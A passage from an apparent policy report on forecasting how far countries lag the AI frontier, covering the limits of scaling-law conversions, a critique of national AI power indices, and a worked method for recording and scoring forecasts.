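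### Where the conversion fails

The conversion assumes a compute-optimal amount of text, but many developers deliberately use more. A.X K1 was trained on about 300 tokens for every parameter it uses at a time. If SK Telecom had half as much text and the same compute, the formula would imply a model twice as large with a reducible loss about 8% lower, so having less data would appear to help. The company would probably keep the model at its current size instead, and its reducible loss would rise by about 7%, more than twice the 3.1% in the table. These figures are rough because the Chinchilla constants come from models that use all their parameters for every token. For models trained on more than the compute-optimal amount of text, a forecaster should hold the size fixed and recalculate the loss directly.

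Losing specialist data is a worse problem, because the scaling law treats all tokens alike. If medical journals make up 1% of a training set and a developer loses all of them, the formula adds less than an hour of lag, but the model may no longer be able to answer questions about rare diseases. More web text or a larger model can't replace what only the journals contained. The forecast for medical ability then needs a separate test and a separate estimate of usable data.

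Repeating text makes moderate shortages less serious. A developer that has lost half its text can train on the rest twice and recover nearly all of the loss. In severe shortages, repetition is hard to combine with a larger model, because large models overfit sooner on repeated text. A developer with a tenth of the text would need ten passes to make up the number of tokens, or a model ten times as large to use up the compute. The forecaster can count the text twice and then convert what is still missing, but shouldn't assume both ten passes and a much larger model.

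The conversion does not cover reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning depends much more on chips than on how many web pages the developer is allowed to copy. In mathematics and programming, a country with many chips and little text could therefore do better than the formula predicts, and one with the opposite mix could do worse.

### Published models of national AI power

Most published comparisons of national AI power add up scores instead of modelling how the inputs work together. For example, the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study of 25 countries, weights private funding and AI publications at 20% each in its AI score, and algorithms, computing power and data at 15% each.

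The index measures data by the number of internet users and the number of broadband connections per person. Belmora could therefore gain up to 15 points out of 100 from its population and broadband network without adding any chips, whereas under a scaling law it would gain nothing from them. The index's commentary describes India and Brazil as having strong data and human capital but too little computing power to benefit fully, but the formula for the score cannot reflect this.

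The other measures are also poorly suited to forecasting. Rosenbach and colleagues measure computing power by the number of ranked supercomputers, which they acknowledge misses total and AI-specific capacity. They measure regulation by the number of AI-related laws a country has passed, so a restrictive law raises the score as much as a helpful one. A quarter of the score comes from the number of notable models and the accuracy of the best ones. These are results, and mixing them with inputs makes it impossible to check whether the inputs predicted them.

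Digital Planet's *The Emerging Geography of AI*, a scorecard from Tufts University, gives data more weight. It scores 25 countries on data, rules, capital and innovation, each worth a quarter of the total. It measures data by broadband use, which is an even weaker guide to training text, since watching films adds to it. But the separate score for rules at least distinguishes having data from being able to use it. According to the scorecard, the fastest-growing pools of data, in countries such as India and Nigeria, are also the least accessible. The OECD's index has no separate component for data. According to *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), it scores 38 countries on research, infrastructure, skills, policy and international co-operation, and its table doesn't include China.

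*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses system dynamics, which tracks how quantities affect each other over time. Its model links a country's chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers to its total computing power and its number of frontier models. Each input can become a bottleneck. If a country has plenty of chips but too little electricity, its computing power stops growing until it builds more power stations, which takes years. This approach is closer to a scaling law than an index is, because a surplus of one input can't simply make up for a shortage of another.

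The model also includes attacks by an adversary, which the seven steps above leave out. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, so a forecast of the AI work a Gulf country can host should allow for such attacks.

So far the model is a set of diagrams. It predicts that a country's AI capability will grow quickly, slow down as resources run short and then level off, but it gives no dates. It leaves out population, language and data law. Clancy and Naugle chose some values arbitrarily, including five frontier models for each new generation of AI. They also base growth on the median notable AI model, whose training compute rose only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025, far below the longer-run fivefold growth at the frontier.

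They tested one part of their work numerically by calculating how long past models should have taken to train and comparing the results with the times developers reported. The estimates ranged from 0.69 to 1.76 times the reported time and averaged 1.05. This is useful support for estimating a training run from its chips, but it doesn't test the links between chips and national power. The team plans to turn the diagrams into a simulation, which could make forecasts with dates.

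*Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) combines population and education with the International Monetary Fund's scores for digital infrastructure, innovation and regulation. It covers 144 countries and checks its measure against their economic output in 2024. But the output data come from roughly the same period as the inputs, so a good fit wouldn't show that the measure can predict anything. Wealth also explains much of what such measures capture. Rosenbach's team notes that many of its own indicators correlate strongly with income per person.

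| Model | How data counts | Can later events prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenbach and colleagues | Internet users and broadband, 15% of the score | No, because the weights are a judgement that users can change |
| Digital Planet | Broadband use, 25% | No, for the same kind of reason |
| Clancy and Naugle | A possible bottleneck | Only in part, until there is a simulation |
| *Beyond headcount and human capital* | No direct measure of training data | Possibly, if it predicted future output |
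| The seven steps | Missing text becomes missing compute | Yes, if the forecaster records the prediction first |

### How to record a forecast

A forecast needs a public scale so that someone can score it later. The ECI is a good choice because Epoch AI holds two models' scores fixed. Other scores still move when new test results arrive, so the forecaster should record which day's data will settle the question. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index takes a model's best result on each test across all settings, so a country whose developers can't afford to run their models at the highest setting will get less from them than the score implies.

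A record for Arden might read as follows:

- Date of forecast: 5 December 2026.
- Question: how many months before 31 December 2027 did any model first reach the ECI of Arden's best model, treating scores within one point as equal?
- What counts: models that companies with headquarters in Arden trained from scratch and released to the public.
- Data: Epoch AI's scores as downloaded on 31 March 2028, which leaves time for testing.
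- Forecast: 5.7 months, with an 80% interval of 3 to 9.
- Inputs: a compute ratio of 4, 75% of the text needed, equal methods and 20-fold yearly growth.
- Simple alternative: the lag will be the same as on the date of the forecast.

The forecaster can then score the interval by its width, plus a penalty of 10 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. (The penalty is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss.) Lower scores are better:

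| 80% interval | Score if the lag is 6 months | Score if the lag is 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 months | 6 | 26 |
| 5 to 7 months | 2 | 42 |
| 0 to 24 months | 24 | 24 |

A narrow interval scores best if it contains the actual value and badly if it doesn't, while a very wide interval never scores well. This discourages both false precision and vagueness.

One result can't show whether the method works, because even a good 80% interval misses one time in five. A forecaster should therefore record forecasts for several countries and dates, and give the simple alternative an interval too, so that both can be scored the same way. If the method doesn't beat the alternative on average, counting chips and text hasn't improved the forecast.

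Recording the inputs makes it easier to explain why a forecast was wrong. If Arden's lag turns out to be 11 months and its largest run was a fifteenth the size of the frontier's, not a quarter as forecast, the chip count was probably wrong, because the formula gives 11 months for that ratio. If the lag is 11 months but the run was as large as expected, the error is more likely in the methods, the growth rate or the link between compute and ability.
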